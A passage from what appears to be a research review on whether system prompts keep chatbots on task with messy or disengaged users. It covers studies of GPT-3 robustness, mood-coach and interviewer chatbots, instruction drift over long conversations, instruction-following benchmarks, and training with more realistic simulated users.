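GPT-3 scored lower than RoBERTa on every original test set, but higher on all but one of the harder sets paired with them. On AdvGLUE, GPT-3 lost 18% of its original score, compared with 44% for RoBERTa. On PAWS, RoBERTa did worse than random guessing.

The domain-shift test also supports the argument about prompts quite directly. Si and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 77.2 on the new sources whether the examples in its prompt came from the original sources or the new ones. They suggest that examples mainly show the model what the task is, and much less what the input will look like. If so, tidy examples in a developer's prompt don't limit the chatbot to users who write tidily.

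However, GPT-3 was far larger than RoBERTa and had learned from far more text, so prompting may explain little of its advantage. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the smaller drops come from the prompting, the training data, the training objective or the architecture. Separating these would require prompting and fine-tuning the same model. The cause may not matter much to a developer choosing between a large prompted model and a small fine-tuned one, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether fine-tuning the large model would make it more fragile.

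GPT-3 still lost 15 points on AdvGLUE. That benchmark's changes to the text are designed to mislead models, so ordinary mistakes may do less harm, and later typo tests on newer models are more direct evidence on that. None of these tests involved a conversation, and Si and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-3 was ready for deployment.

### A mood coach with eighteen prompts

Kumar and colleagues did test conversations, with a GPT-3 chatbot that talked to people for five minutes to help them manage their mood. They built each prompt from three parts:

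- **Identity:** a coach or a friend.
- **Intent:** asking open-ended questions for reflection, replacing negative thoughts with more realistic ones (as in cognitive behavioural therapy), or defining a problem and planning a solution.
- **Behaviour:** "strong interpersonal skills", a combination of optimism, flexibility and empathy, or a longer description of a trustworthy and supportive listener.

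The combinations make 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 prompts, and each participant talked to a chatbot that was randomly given one of them. The participants were 945 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers excluded the ratings of 114 participants who gave the same answer to every question, even to questions with opposite meanings.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the remaining 831 people on average rated the chatbot's expertise at 4.07, their willingness to talk to it again at 3.44 and their trust in it at 2.98. They rated the risk of using it at 3.51, which is fairly high. None of the three parts of the prompt had a detectable effect on these ratings. A co-author with training in psychology read all of the roughly 900 transcripts and found none that suggested serious risk, and a second co-author confirmed this.

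If 18 sensible prompts do about equally well, a developer does not need to find a special wording, which is encouraging for this view. Only about 46 people rated each prompt, but comparing coaches with friends uses the whole sample.

However, the ratings may not have been sensitive enough to detect real differences between prompts. Participants who were keen on new technology rated the chatbot as riskier than others did, yet were more willing to use it again. This could partly reflect a tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which would obscure any differences between prompts. The 114 participants excluded for inattention were probably also the most like disengaged users.

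The transcripts show more than the ratings do about how the chatbot handled different users. One participant wrote almost nothing: "Reduce anger", then "relaxation techniques", "meditation" and "yes". The chatbot at first responded to a request for tips by reciting its own instructions, including the promise of attention "with no expectation of reciprocity". But it recovered, using the participant's short replies to narrow the problem down and then leading a breathing exercise.

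The chatbot did much worse with a bored user who wanted something fun to do. Acting as a problem-solving coach, it suggested going for a walk or run, calling a friend or finding a hobby. The user answered that the weather was bad and everyone was at work. The chatbot suggested a sport, then a book, a film or a project around the house, and the user said it was hard to focus on such things. The chatbot then concluded that the user was bored and repeated its original list, including the walk and the phone call that the user had already ruled out.

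The user pointed out the repetition. The chatbot proposed brainstorming together, the user told it to go first, and it offered the book, the film and the project again. By the end it had given each list three times. It kept acknowledging the complaints, once replying that the user seemed to feel they were going in circles, but carried on as before. The user's last message was "I don't think you are the right person to converse with".

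The user's messages were all easy to understand. Kumar and colleagues blame the chatbot for sticking too closely to its prompt, which called for multiple solutions and a choice of the best one. Another possible cause is the transcript itself, because each repetition of a list makes another more likely. Replaying the conversation with a different prompt, or with the repeated lists deleted, could separate the two explanations.

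A defender can point out that GPT-3 was a weak model by later standards and that the prompt didn't say what to do when a user rejects a suggestion. The researchers also picked this conversation to illustrate a problem and do not report how many others were like it. These are fair points, but a missing instruction can be blamed for any failure. That explanation is convincing only if developers can write the instruction before they see the failure, and if adding it does not cause new failures.

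### Nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker (2020) used OpenAI's standard question-answering prompt, which consisted of five factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 did well on ordinary questions, but it also gave direct answers to nonsense questions. It answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that you sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

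Lacker noted that the prompt had no examples of nonsense and that a different prompt might change the behaviour drastically. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon demonstrated this by adding two examples of nonsense questions and an introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected the question about bonks. Cammarata's explanation was that the model had been predicting how the AI in the text would respond, and nothing in the original prompt suggested that this AI would ever object.

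Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tested a longer version of this prompt. GPT-3 caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions and correctly accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it misjudged were ones nobody could be expected to answer, such as a request for the password to a certain executive's email account, so "yo be real" was a reasonable response to them.

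Other mistakes came from the examples in the prompt. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both of the examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions fixed this. GPT-3 also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", because one of the nonsense examples mentioned rainbows and Hawaii. Sabeti had written the Hawaii question to resemble that example, but the hard-drive question was an ordinary factual one, so a developer can cause such mistakes by accident.

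Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating the ordinary from the unusual rather than sense from nonsense. To test this, Davis (2022) wrote a prompt that allowed three responses: the answer, "I don't know", or "yo be real" for pure nonsense. GPT-3 responded "yo be real" to a question about whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, which is odd but easy to answer. It responded "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Based on a small sample, Davis judged it better than chance at telling the three categories apart but "certainly not reliable".

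If Davis was right, an instruction to reject nonsense could make a chatbot turn away people who merely express themselves unusually. Si and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Some of the questions gave too little information for an answer, so the right choice was "cannot be determined" or something similar. The researchers varied the examples in GPT-3's prompt:

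| Examples in the prompt | Correct when no answer was possible | Correct when the text gave the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only unanswerable questions, with neutral answers | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| A balanced mixture | 96.8% | 76.0% |

When the prompt contained only unanswerable examples, GPT-3 declined to answer almost everything. Written instructions had a similar but milder effect. Si and colleagues took a prompt whose examples encouraged stereotyped guesses and added an instruction to treat groups equally and to choose the unknown option when information was insufficient. Accuracy on the unanswerable questions rose from 2.6% to 96.6%, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 97.3% to 51.5%. A developer who adds "if the answer is unclear, ask again" to the booking chatbot should therefore test it on clear answers as well as unclear ones.

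The episode also bears on the argument from training text. In the discussion of *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that GPT-3 simulates characters and needs explicit instructions to simulate a truthful one. Another objects that people write "I don't know" on the internet all the time, and that even the later models behind ChatGPT still frequently made things up. The objection is a good one, because the training text includes plenty of people pointing out nonsense, yet that alone did not make GPT-3 do so by default. Whether a model can point out nonsense when prompted is a separate question from whether it does so unprompted, and tests of GPT-3 cannot settle either question for current models.

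### Interviews by a prompted model

An interview is a harder test of prompting than a single question, because the chatbot has to respond to whatever people write and still cover its topics. Researchers have run hundreds of these interviews, with mixed results.

Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2025), in *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, interviewed 399 employees of a large technology company about the values that AI systems should respect. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The first always followed up by asking the person to elaborate and to give an example. The second used GPT-3.5-turbo to write follow-up questions based on the person's answers. The third did the same and also summarized the conversation at the end for the person to check.

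| | Fixed follow-ups | Model's follow-ups | Model's follow-ups and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (11-point scale) | 5.2 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Words written per person | 258 | 255 | 242 |

People clearly liked the model's questions better, but they did not write more. In the 39 conversations whose answers the researchers graded, answers to the model were no more relevant, clear or specific than answers to the fixed script, and no more likely to reveal a person's reasons or experiences. Across all three chatbots, 87% of the graded passages were fully relevant, but only 22% contained a concrete example to support the person's view. The model's follow-ups did make the conversations less repetitive and less unnatural. The model could also answer a request for clarification and return to the topic.

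During development, Cuevas and colleagues instructed the model to check for bad-faith answers before replying, and gave it examples. This worked in simple cases, but testers who tried to derail the conversation succeeded after enough attempts. The researchers went ahead because they expected employees to act in good faith at work, and they caution that others may not be able to assume this.

Their findings about prompts fit those on the mood coach. Telling the model that it was a professional interviewer made no noticeable difference, just as it had not mattered whether Kumar's chatbot was a coach or a friend. Having the model list the person's opinion, the reasons given and whatever remained unanswered before writing its next question helped much more. A prompt's clarity seems to depend more on giving the model a concrete procedure than on choosing the right character for it.

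This is only partial evidence that a prompt can keep a chatbot on course, because ordinary software chose the topics, allowed one reply to each question and then moved on. The researchers also tried giving the model details of each person's job to make its questions more personal, but had to stop because the model then had trouble staying on topic.

The interviewer in *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) has much less of this scaffolding. A single model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, runs the whole interview from one system prompt, which contains a role, an outline of the topics and general rules drawn from sociologists' advice on interviewing. When someone cannot answer, the model should try the question from a different angle before moving on. If someone brings up an unrelated subject, it should redirect the conversation to the interview. It can also output a code that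 makes the software close the chat, for instance when the person does not want to continue.

Geiecke and Jaravel call these interviews robust, meaning that their quality holds up across topics and by several measures. They did not add typos or recruit difficult respondents. They changed the topic by replacing one paragraph of the prompt, and ran 20 interviews on seven topics, including housing, climate change and voting. Sociology PhD students then compared the interviewer with human experts working by text chat. On a scale where 3 is an average expert and 5 the best, the mean grade was 2.95. No interview got a 5, and only one grade was a 1.

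In a later comparison, the graders read transcripts without being told whether a human or an AI had conducted each interview. They graded the written interviews relative to what an expert could achieve by text chat, and the AI interviewer averaged 3.2 while human interviewers averaged 2.8. With about 16 grades for each, that difference could easily be chance, but the prompted model showed no sign of being worse. A voice version of the AI scored 3.9, and human interviewers working face to face scored 3.6.

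The best evidence on thin answers comes from an experiment in which Geiecke and Jaravel asked 466 Americans what makes life meaningful, randomly assigning them to either an AI interview or text boxes with the main questions. People wrote an average of 460 words in the interviews and 190 in the boxes. In 75% of comparisons, sociology students found the interview more informative than a text-box response of similar rank in length. Only 12% of the people interviewed would have preferred text boxes, though some complained of repetitive questions.

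Much of the gain may come simply from asking again, rather than from the model's skill at drawing people out. The text boxes had no follow-up questions, and in the study by Cuevas and colleagues, fixed follow-ups produced as many words as the model's. A fairer test would add a third group that gets "Can you tell me more?" after every answer. GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-3.5-turbo, so it might do better than fixed follow-ups where the older model did not.

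Even in these interviews, GPT-4o did not follow every clear instruction. The prompt limits it to one question per message, but Geiecke and Jaravel report that models have trouble doing this consistently. This is a minor fault in an interview, but it shows that models don't always follow a rule in the prompt, even when it is clear.

Some of the paid participants only wanted to finish, and others appeared to be using a language model to write their answers. Geiecke and Jaravel point out that the interviewer's probing questions can make fake answers easier to detect than they would be in a text box. They do not report that the interviewer got these participants to answer seriously. Detecting fake answers helps a researcher, who can leave the transcript out of the analysis, but a clinic or a restaurant still has to serve the person who gave them.

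## The view that a prompt cannot hold a whole conversation on course

Critics of prompting can grant that a capable model understands most messy messages and still doubt that a prompt can keep a whole conversation on course. When the booking chatbot writes its first reply, the system prompt is nearly all of the text the model continues. After twenty messages, the prompt may be a small part of that text, and the messages since then also influence the next reply. A digression, a misunderstanding or a run of similar replies can pull the chatbot away from its instructions.

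A prompt's effect is also hard to predict, because its phrases don't each control a single behaviour. A phrase that the developer adds to fix one reply can change others that were fine. Even a small rate of faults per reply can spoil a large share of conversations, because each conversation contains many replies.

### Collecting health reports with GPT-3

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested prompted chatbots in whole conversations with people. They used the most capable version of GPT-3 available in June 2022 and had it ask about the previous day's sleep, meals, work or exercise. Each prompt gave the chatbot a job, such as sleep expert or dietitian, and four or five facts to collect. For sleep, these were when the person went to bed, how long they took to fall asleep, whether they woke in the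 night, when they got up, and how they rated their sleep from 1 to 10. The prompts contained no example conversations.

The four prompt designs differed in two ways. The prompt listed the facts to collect either in a sentence or as a form with blanks, and it either did or did not add that the chatbot always shows empathy and engages the customer. Each of the 48 participants talked to chatbots with one design, twice on each topic, reporting a good day and then a bad one. They could make up their answers. A researcher read all 374 resulting conversations to see which facts the chatbot had obtained.

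| Prompt design | Facts collected | Conversations that ended naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Form, with empathy | 83% | 71.4% |
| Form, without empathy | 77% | 76.0% |
| Description, with empathy | 72% | 77.9% |
| Description, without empathy | 83% | 78.2% |
| All designs | 79% | 75.7% |

Chatbots collected data better with the sentence about empathy when the prompt contained a form, but worse when it contained a description. Wei and colleagues report only the decline, from 83% to 72%, as statistically significant. A developer who had tested the sentence only with the form would have had no reason to expect that decline.

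Small talk may explain part of the fall. When the descriptive prompt included the sentence about empathy, comments, suggestions and chat took up more of the conversation, while the share of follow-up questions hardly changed. Across all four designs, though, the more of a conversation a chatbot spent on follow-up questions about details that were not on the list, the fewer of the required facts it collected. Chatbots also collected fewer facts when participants reported bad days. When a participant said they had not exercised, for example, the chatbot tended to sympathize and ask why, which left less of the conversation for the required facts.

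The chatbots were also more likely to skip facts that came late in the prompt. They covered the first item in 90.3% of conversations, but missed the last one about 40% of the time for sleep and work. Position may not be the only reason. The last item for sleep was a rating out of 10, which counted only if the participant gave a number, and the chatbot sometimes just asked whether they had slept well. For meals, the last item was how the person felt after eating, which the chatbots rarely missed because they often asked about this after each meal.

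These results come from users who were fairly easy for a chatbot to handle. Everyone was fluent in English and had used a chatbot before. Of the 54 people who finished the study, Wei and colleagues excluded six from the analysis, one for making many grammatical errors and five for completing fewer than half of the conversations. Those six were the participants most like the error-prone and disengaged users that a public chatbot has to serve.

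Wei and colleagues themselves were encouraged by the results. Of the 48 participants, 39 rated the chatbot's understanding at 4 or 5 out of 5. It also handled some digressions. When a participant asked the life coach for a 6 am wake-up call, it said it could not provide one and offered tips on getting up early.

### One fault in fifteen replies

Wei and colleagues judged 257 of the chatbots' 3,916 messages to be faulty, which is 6.6%, or about one in fifteen. The average conversation had about ten chatbot messages. If every message had the same chance of a fault, whatever had happened before, the chance of at least one fault in ten messages would be

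1 − (1 − 0.066)¹⁰ ≈ 0.49

or about half of all conversations.

The true share of conversations with faults is lower because faults cluster. A chatbot that has repeated itself once is likely to do so again, so one conversation can contain several of the 257 faults. If every affected conversation had three faults, for example, only about 86 of the 374 conversations, or 23%, would be affected. Word-for-word repetition occurred in just 31 conversations. Clustering means that fewer users encounter faults, but those who do tend to encounter several.

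The most common fault was repetition, which occurred in 147 messages. In another 45, the chatbot seemed to be talking to itself. For example, it told a participant that "the customer" did not appear to have been very active. The rest included stray symbols, invented answers and misunderstandings. When one participant reported an hour of cardio, the chatbot asked how long the workout had lasted, and when the participant complained, it apologized for seeming rude. When another said they had skipped their workout, the chatbot apparently misread this as skipping rope and praised it as good exercise for the heart.

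Once a chatbot repeats itself, the repetition in the transcript makes more repetition likely. Suppose it begins a message with praise and then asks a question starting with "Can you". By the third such message, the transcript contains a clear pattern, and language models are especially good at continuing patterns. One participant who was trying to install some software got a string of these messages, each asking for a little more detail about the same plan. Wei and colleagues had raised a setting that discourages the model from reusing words, but loops still occurred. The same process may explain why Kumar and colleagues' chatbot kept offering its bored user the same lists.

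Some of this repetition did no harm, as more than half of the messages that merely resembled earlier ones restated what the participant had said and still moved the conversation forward. But of the 91 conversations that did not end naturally, participants cut about 36 short after the chatbot repeated itself, or nearly one in ten of all conversations. They left about 44 others that had no obvious fault. Some of these people may simply have had enough, since they could move on whenever they thought the conversation was over.

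Wei and colleagues suggest having the model write three candidate replies each time, so the software can discard exact repeats and choose the one least like the previous message. For the form with empathy, they estimate that simple filters could deal with about 80% of the faults. This would help developers, but it also supports the critics, because the filters work outside the prompt. The interviewer built by Cuevas and colleagues also relied on ordinary software to move from one topic to the next.

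### Writing prompts by trial and error

Several of the faults may have been side effects of the prompts. When Wei and colleagues added their questions to OpenAI's example of a helpful, friendly AI assistant, the chatbot wandered off the subject and sounded like customer service. Giving it a specific job seemed to help in informal trials, but roles made no detectable difference in the larger experiment by Kumar and colleagues.

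Laying the facts out as a form made the chatbot ask for them more directly. But the form marked its blanks with arrows, and arrows then appeared in 16 of the chatbot's messages. Writing the prompt in the first person seemed to make the chatbot sound more human, but may also have caused it to talk to itself. A developer would quickly find the arrows and remove them. The self-talk would be harder to find and fix, because it appeared in only about one message in ninety and its link to the first-person wording is a guess.

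Careful testing could catch such problems, but people who write prompts don't necessarily do it. Much of the appeal of prompting is that anyone can do it, and *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied people without expertise in AI. The researchers built a prototype tool for designing chatbots that supported the systematic evaluation of prompts, but the participants who used it explored prompts "opportunistically, not systematically". Two obstacles were a tendency to overgeneralize and expectations carried over from giving instructions to people.

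One successful trial conversation is weak evidence that a prompt works reliably. A chatbot that fails in 20% of conversations will get through three trials without a failure about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A restaurant manager testing such a chatbot would need 14 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and would need to run them again after each change to the prompt. The manager might trust the chatbot sooner because a new waiter who is told once to ask again when an order is unclear can be expected to do so sensibly all evening.

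### How instructions lose force

An instruction that works at first may stop working later. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) reports an example in which a user asks for every reply to begin with the letter r and stay under 200 words. The unmodified model began its first reply with r, but not its fourth or tenth.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to measure this effect. The researchers had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To check whether a copy still followed that instruction at a given round, they replaced the other copy's latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program estimated how likely the answer was to be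 in French. The test question did not become part of the conversation, so they could repeat the check at every round without affecting the dialogue.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts with matching tests and ran 200 conversations between two copies of a model, using random pairs of prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, followed its prompt less and less over the eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could pick up only from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt more consistently, but its performance still fell by about 10%. Both models are now old, and few real users write as if they were following a secret instruction.

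The proposed cause is attention decay. When a model generates a token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share of attention is the sum of the weights on its tokens. If attention were spread evenly, a 120-token prompt would have a 50% share once the whole text reached 240 tokens and a 10% share at 1,200 tokens. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, Li and colleagues found that the prompt's share instead stayed nearly level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. In their simplified mathematical model, the drop comes from the other speaker's messages, which bring in text unlike the prompt.

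As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this shows only that attention decay and the loss of instructions happen together. They got somewhat stronger evidence by raising the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scaling down the other weights to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its prompt better, although stronger settings also lowered its score on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also worked, and did better than the attention method late in the conversation. A developer who uses a model through a company's service cannot change its attention, but can repeat the prompt.

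Newer models still drift out of some roles. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Model judges rated 18 symptoms in each stretch of conversation, for a total between 0 and 54. Over 28 turns, half of them the student's, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

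Leins and colleagues also tested reminders, which the software inserted for a single reply and then removed:

| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its role | 22–27% |
| The full description of the role | 35–38% |
| A correction written by a second model that monitored the conversation | 87% |

The lower figure in each range is for reminders sent on a fixed schedule, and the higher figure is for reminders sent only after the software detected drift. The difference was too small to rule out chance. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. Reminders in which the monitoring model identified the faded symptoms for the student were far more effective than reminders that repeated the whole role.

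The role of a distractible teenager is far from the polite, organized assistant that most companies train their models to be. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an account in which a model left to talk without a human partner settles into whatever character its training reinforced most. If that is right, a role should drift more the further it is from the model's usual manner. This fits with Leins and colleagues' decision to leave out mild and default roles, which had shown negligible drift in earlier work. A booking chatbot meant to be friendly and helpful may drift little, but one that must keep its answers short, withhold advice or stick to a fixed order of questions is probably at greater risk.

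A model's usual manner isn't perfectly stable either. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of models with no system prompt over up to 15 turns with a simulated user. The models stayed close to their normal assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in philosophical conversations about AI and in therapy-like conversations about users' emotional problems. The therapy finding matters more for a mood coach than for a restaurant chatbot. Because drift varied with the subject, the number of turns alone is a poor guide to how much to expect.

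*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations in very long coding sessions and found that some drifted strongly and others only weakly. Neither the company that made a model nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted how strongly it drifted. Compaction, which condenses the earlier turns, did not reliably restore a model's original manner, so developers cannot count on a summary to undo the drift.

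### What newer models can hold on to

An obvious objection to this view is that most of the evidence for it is old. Wei and colleagues expected models better trained to follow instructions to collect facts more diligently, and models have since become better at following instructions. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 507 conversations with system prompts written by human experts. The conversations averaged 11 turns, and a model passed only if its final reply met every one of about ten criteria.

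| Model, with reasoning on | Passed every criterion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.8% |

The best model's 27% failure rate comes from a strict test, in which a pass required meeting ten criteria at once. If misses were independent, its 72.8% pass rate would mean that it met each criterion about 97% of the time. He and colleagues also kept only conversations in which a model had already failed, so ordinary conversations should go better. The models date from 2025, and gains of 8 to 13 points from one version to the next suggest that their successors do better.

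More recent evidence also casts doubt on whether models forget instructions in conversations of ordinary length. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on conversations with four to ten user messages. The models followed instructions from the first message as often as those from the last, and they did no worse in longer conversations than in shorter ones.

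Models struggled when they had to satisfy several instructions at once. In the part of the test that covered exact rules of form, such as putting a keyword at a certain position, the average model succeeded on 33.4% of tasks with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Each rule was about as hard as before, but there were more chances to miss one. Models did much better with instructions typical of system prompts, such as keeping a persona or staying within a subject, and met 90.6% of them. This suggests that the number of rules in a prompt should concern developers more than the length of the conversation.

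However, the test protected models from their own earlier mistakes. Xu and colleagues had a strong model write the earlier replies in advance, and each model under test wrote only the last one. A model therefore could not get into a loop or build on its own misunderstanding, which is how many of the GPT-3 conversations went wrong. If anything, the competent earlier replies gave it a good pattern to continue.

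*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, most of them open, in 50-turn conversations that included each model's own earlier replies. The instructions came from the user, not a system prompt, and were rules of form or style such as "All responses must be snarky". Accuracy is the share of replies that met every rule in force.

| Instructions | Average fall in accuracy, first to last turn | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
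|---|---|---|
| One from the start | 26% | At most 12% |
| Three from the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added gradually | 63% | 40% |

The last row mixes two effects, because the final reply had to satisfy three rules and the first only one. Some of the decline in the other rows may have come from lost text. When a conversation became too long for a model to take in, the software dropped the oldest turns, which for some models could have included the instruction. But accuracy also fell by 27% on average in a version of the test where every current rule was at most 15 turns old, so lost text cannot explain the whole decline.

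When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its starting level, even late in the conversation, and then declined faster than before. Models can evidently still follow a recent instruction late in a long conversation, which is a strong argument for repeating important instructions.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, go further and argue that drift levels off by itself. They had three open models play customers on τ-bench and compared each model's predicted next words with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard. The measure, D, is 0 when the predictions are identical. They then fitted a line to the change in D from one turn to the next:

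change in D = a + b × D

If b is negative, D tends to shrink when it is large and grow when it is small, so it settles around −a / b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, this level was 20.4, and 17.6 when the software restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns.

The fitted line is weaker evidence than it looks. Any noisy measurement tends to fall after an unusually high value and rise after a low one, so b can be negative even if nothing is pulling the model back. D also stayed within a fairly narrow band throughout these short conversations, which is more convincing. Still, a chatbot could settle at a level where it neglects half its instructions, and the students played by newer models in the study by Leins and colleagues were still losing their symptoms at turn 28. One possible reason, which Leins and colleagues raise but did not test, is that a customer's requests keep reminding the model of its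 task, whereas a friend's chat about school does not. A user who wanders off the subject or replies "whatever" would provide fewer reminders.

The developer can supply these reminders instead. Restating the goal helped in both studies, and *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeating the instructions at the end of a prompt often brought compliance back to 90–100%. For the booking chatbot, the software could add a line before each reply saying that the cuisine and the day are settled and the part of town is still missing. This is still prompting and needs no fine-tuning. But the line has to stay accurate. If the software wrongly records Wednesday because the user typed "W", the reminder will repeat the mistake in every turn.

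## The view that robustness has to be trained in

Reminders can keep an instruction in force, but the developer has to think of the instruction first. A third view is that prompting cannot make a chatbot robust, because people can be unclear or difficult in more ways than a system prompt can list. The booking chatbot's developer might write "if the answer is unclear, ask again". That handles "W" but does little for a customer who answers half the question, or who replies "whatever you think" and then rejects every suggestion. Each added rule is also one more that the model can miss. On this view, the model needs training with many kinds of user so that it responds sensibly without a rule for each case.

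Clean practice conversations could leave a model unprepared for unclear or disengaged users. Training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of responses that led to good results in its practice conversations. If the practice user always states every detail, a clarifying question uncovers nothing and uses up a turn, so the model never learns when to ask one. Developers who train on simulated conversations usually have an ordinary language model play the user, which creates the "easy mode" that Zhou and colleagues described. When a real customer gives an unclear answer, the chatbot has had no practice at handling it, and a poor reply can make the customer's next message even harder to handle.

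The view is that training helps more than a better prompt would, and that the training has to include difficult users. Many experiments compare one kind of training with another, which tests only the second claim.

### Varied training data and message rewriting

People write to chatbots a little differently from how they write to human staff. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the difference in customer conversations and tested two remedies. A workshop abstract, *Stylistic Shifts in Human–LLM Conversations*, summarizes the same findings. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each customer message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. Zhang and Yu found no detectable difference in how informative, clear or emotional the messages were.

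This is a distribution shift for any company that trains a chatbot on old transcripts from its human agents. To see whether the shift matters, Zhang and Yu fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 13,000 opening messages to human agents, training it to pick the customer's intent from a fixed list. They then tested it on 1,357 messages that customers sent to chatbots.

The first remedy was to vary the training data by having Claude rewrite the messages in a minimal style and an enriched style. For example, a polite request for help with a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?" in the minimal style. The enriched version opened with "Good afternoon!" and ended with thanks. The second remedy changed the customer's message at the time of use, without changing the model. If a message scored 2 or below for grammar, politeness or vocabulary, Claude rewrote it in the style of messages to human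 agents.

| Remedy | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on minimal-style messages only | −2.6% |
| Train on enriched messages only | −1.8% |
| Train on the originals and both rewritten styles | +2.9% |
| Keep the original training and rewrite customers' messages | −1.9% |

Zhang and Yu publish only relative changes, for privacy reasons. If the original model had been right 80% of the time, the varied training would have raised that to 82.3% and rewriting would have lowered it to 78.5%. Out of 1,357 answers, about 31 more would have been correct with varied training and about 21 fewer with rewriting.

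Rewriting may do harm because the rewriter has to interpret the message before the chatbot sees it. If the rewriter turns "W" into "I would like to come on Wednesday, please", the chatbot receives a clear statement that the customer never made. Rewriting also had little to repair, since the curt messages were as informative as the polite ones.

Training on minimal-style messages alone lowered accuracy, which is more surprising because chatbot users do write more tersely. Claude probably overdid the style, since its rewrites scored 15.8% lower than the originals for grammar and 12.8% lower for vocabulary, several times the real differences. The combined training set was more polished on average than the originals, so its benefit can't have come from matching the typical chatbot user. Variety is a plausible explanation, but the combined set also contained more messages, and the experiment does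 not separate the two effects.

These results are a better argument against fine-tuning on one narrow style than against prompting. Every version of the classifier was fine-tuned, and Zhang and Yu did not test a general model with only a prompt. Rewriting was meant to make messages resemble a narrow training set, which a prompted chatbot does not have. Claude was working from a prompt when it read and rewrote the terse messages, and accuracy fell only slightly. The test covered only opening messages, so it does not measure how either remedy affects a whole conversation.

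### Persona Policies

Training on whole conversations requires practice users who respond. Persona Policies, the method introduced in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, searches automatically for instructions that make simulated users behave more like real ones. The search repeats four steps:

1. A short program has a language model invent between five and ten personas for a task, such as a distracted commuter or a privacy-conscious skeptic. It writes instructions for how each one communicates, leaving the customer's goal unchanged.
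2. A user simulator follows each set of instructions in a conversation with an agent.
3. Software compares the simulated users with real ones.
4. Another language model reads the scores and some of the conversations, then edits the program.

The researchers allowed up to 70 rounds. The first program used general traits such as "terse" and "skeptical". Later versions gave much more specific directions, such as answering only the last thing the agent asked or leaving order numbers out of the opening message.

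The comparison with real users uses 19 features that software can count in a user's messages. Eight describe communication style, three how the user gives information, five how the user handles uncertainty and clarification, and three how the user reacts to errors. In retail conversations, for instance, real customers averaged 9.2 words per message, compared with 54.6 for the default simulator and 11.4 for Persona Policies.

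The human-likeness score comes from a classifier that learned to tell real users from the default simulator. It is the probability, averaged over conversations, that the classifier gives to the user being real. This score alone could reward ten copies of one convincing customer, so the search also measures coverage. It treats the 19 features as coordinates, which makes each user a point in space, and calculates:

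coverage = 1 − (A + B) / 2D

A is the average distance from each real user to the nearest simulated user, B is the average distance from each simulated user to the nearest real one, and D is the average distance between real users. A negative result counts as zero. Ten simulated copies of a typical customer would have a small B but a large A, because many real users would be far from that customer. The search maximizes a weighted average of human-likeness and coverage.

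With Qwen3-Next playing retail customers, human-likeness rose from 0.11 for the default simulator to 0.78, and coverage rose from 0.05 to 0.60. Real people scored 0.95 on human-likeness and 0.61 on coverage. The coverage scores of 0.60 and 0.61 are not fully comparable, because the human score is for groups of three and the simulated one is for groups of ten, which have more chances to land near any given real user.

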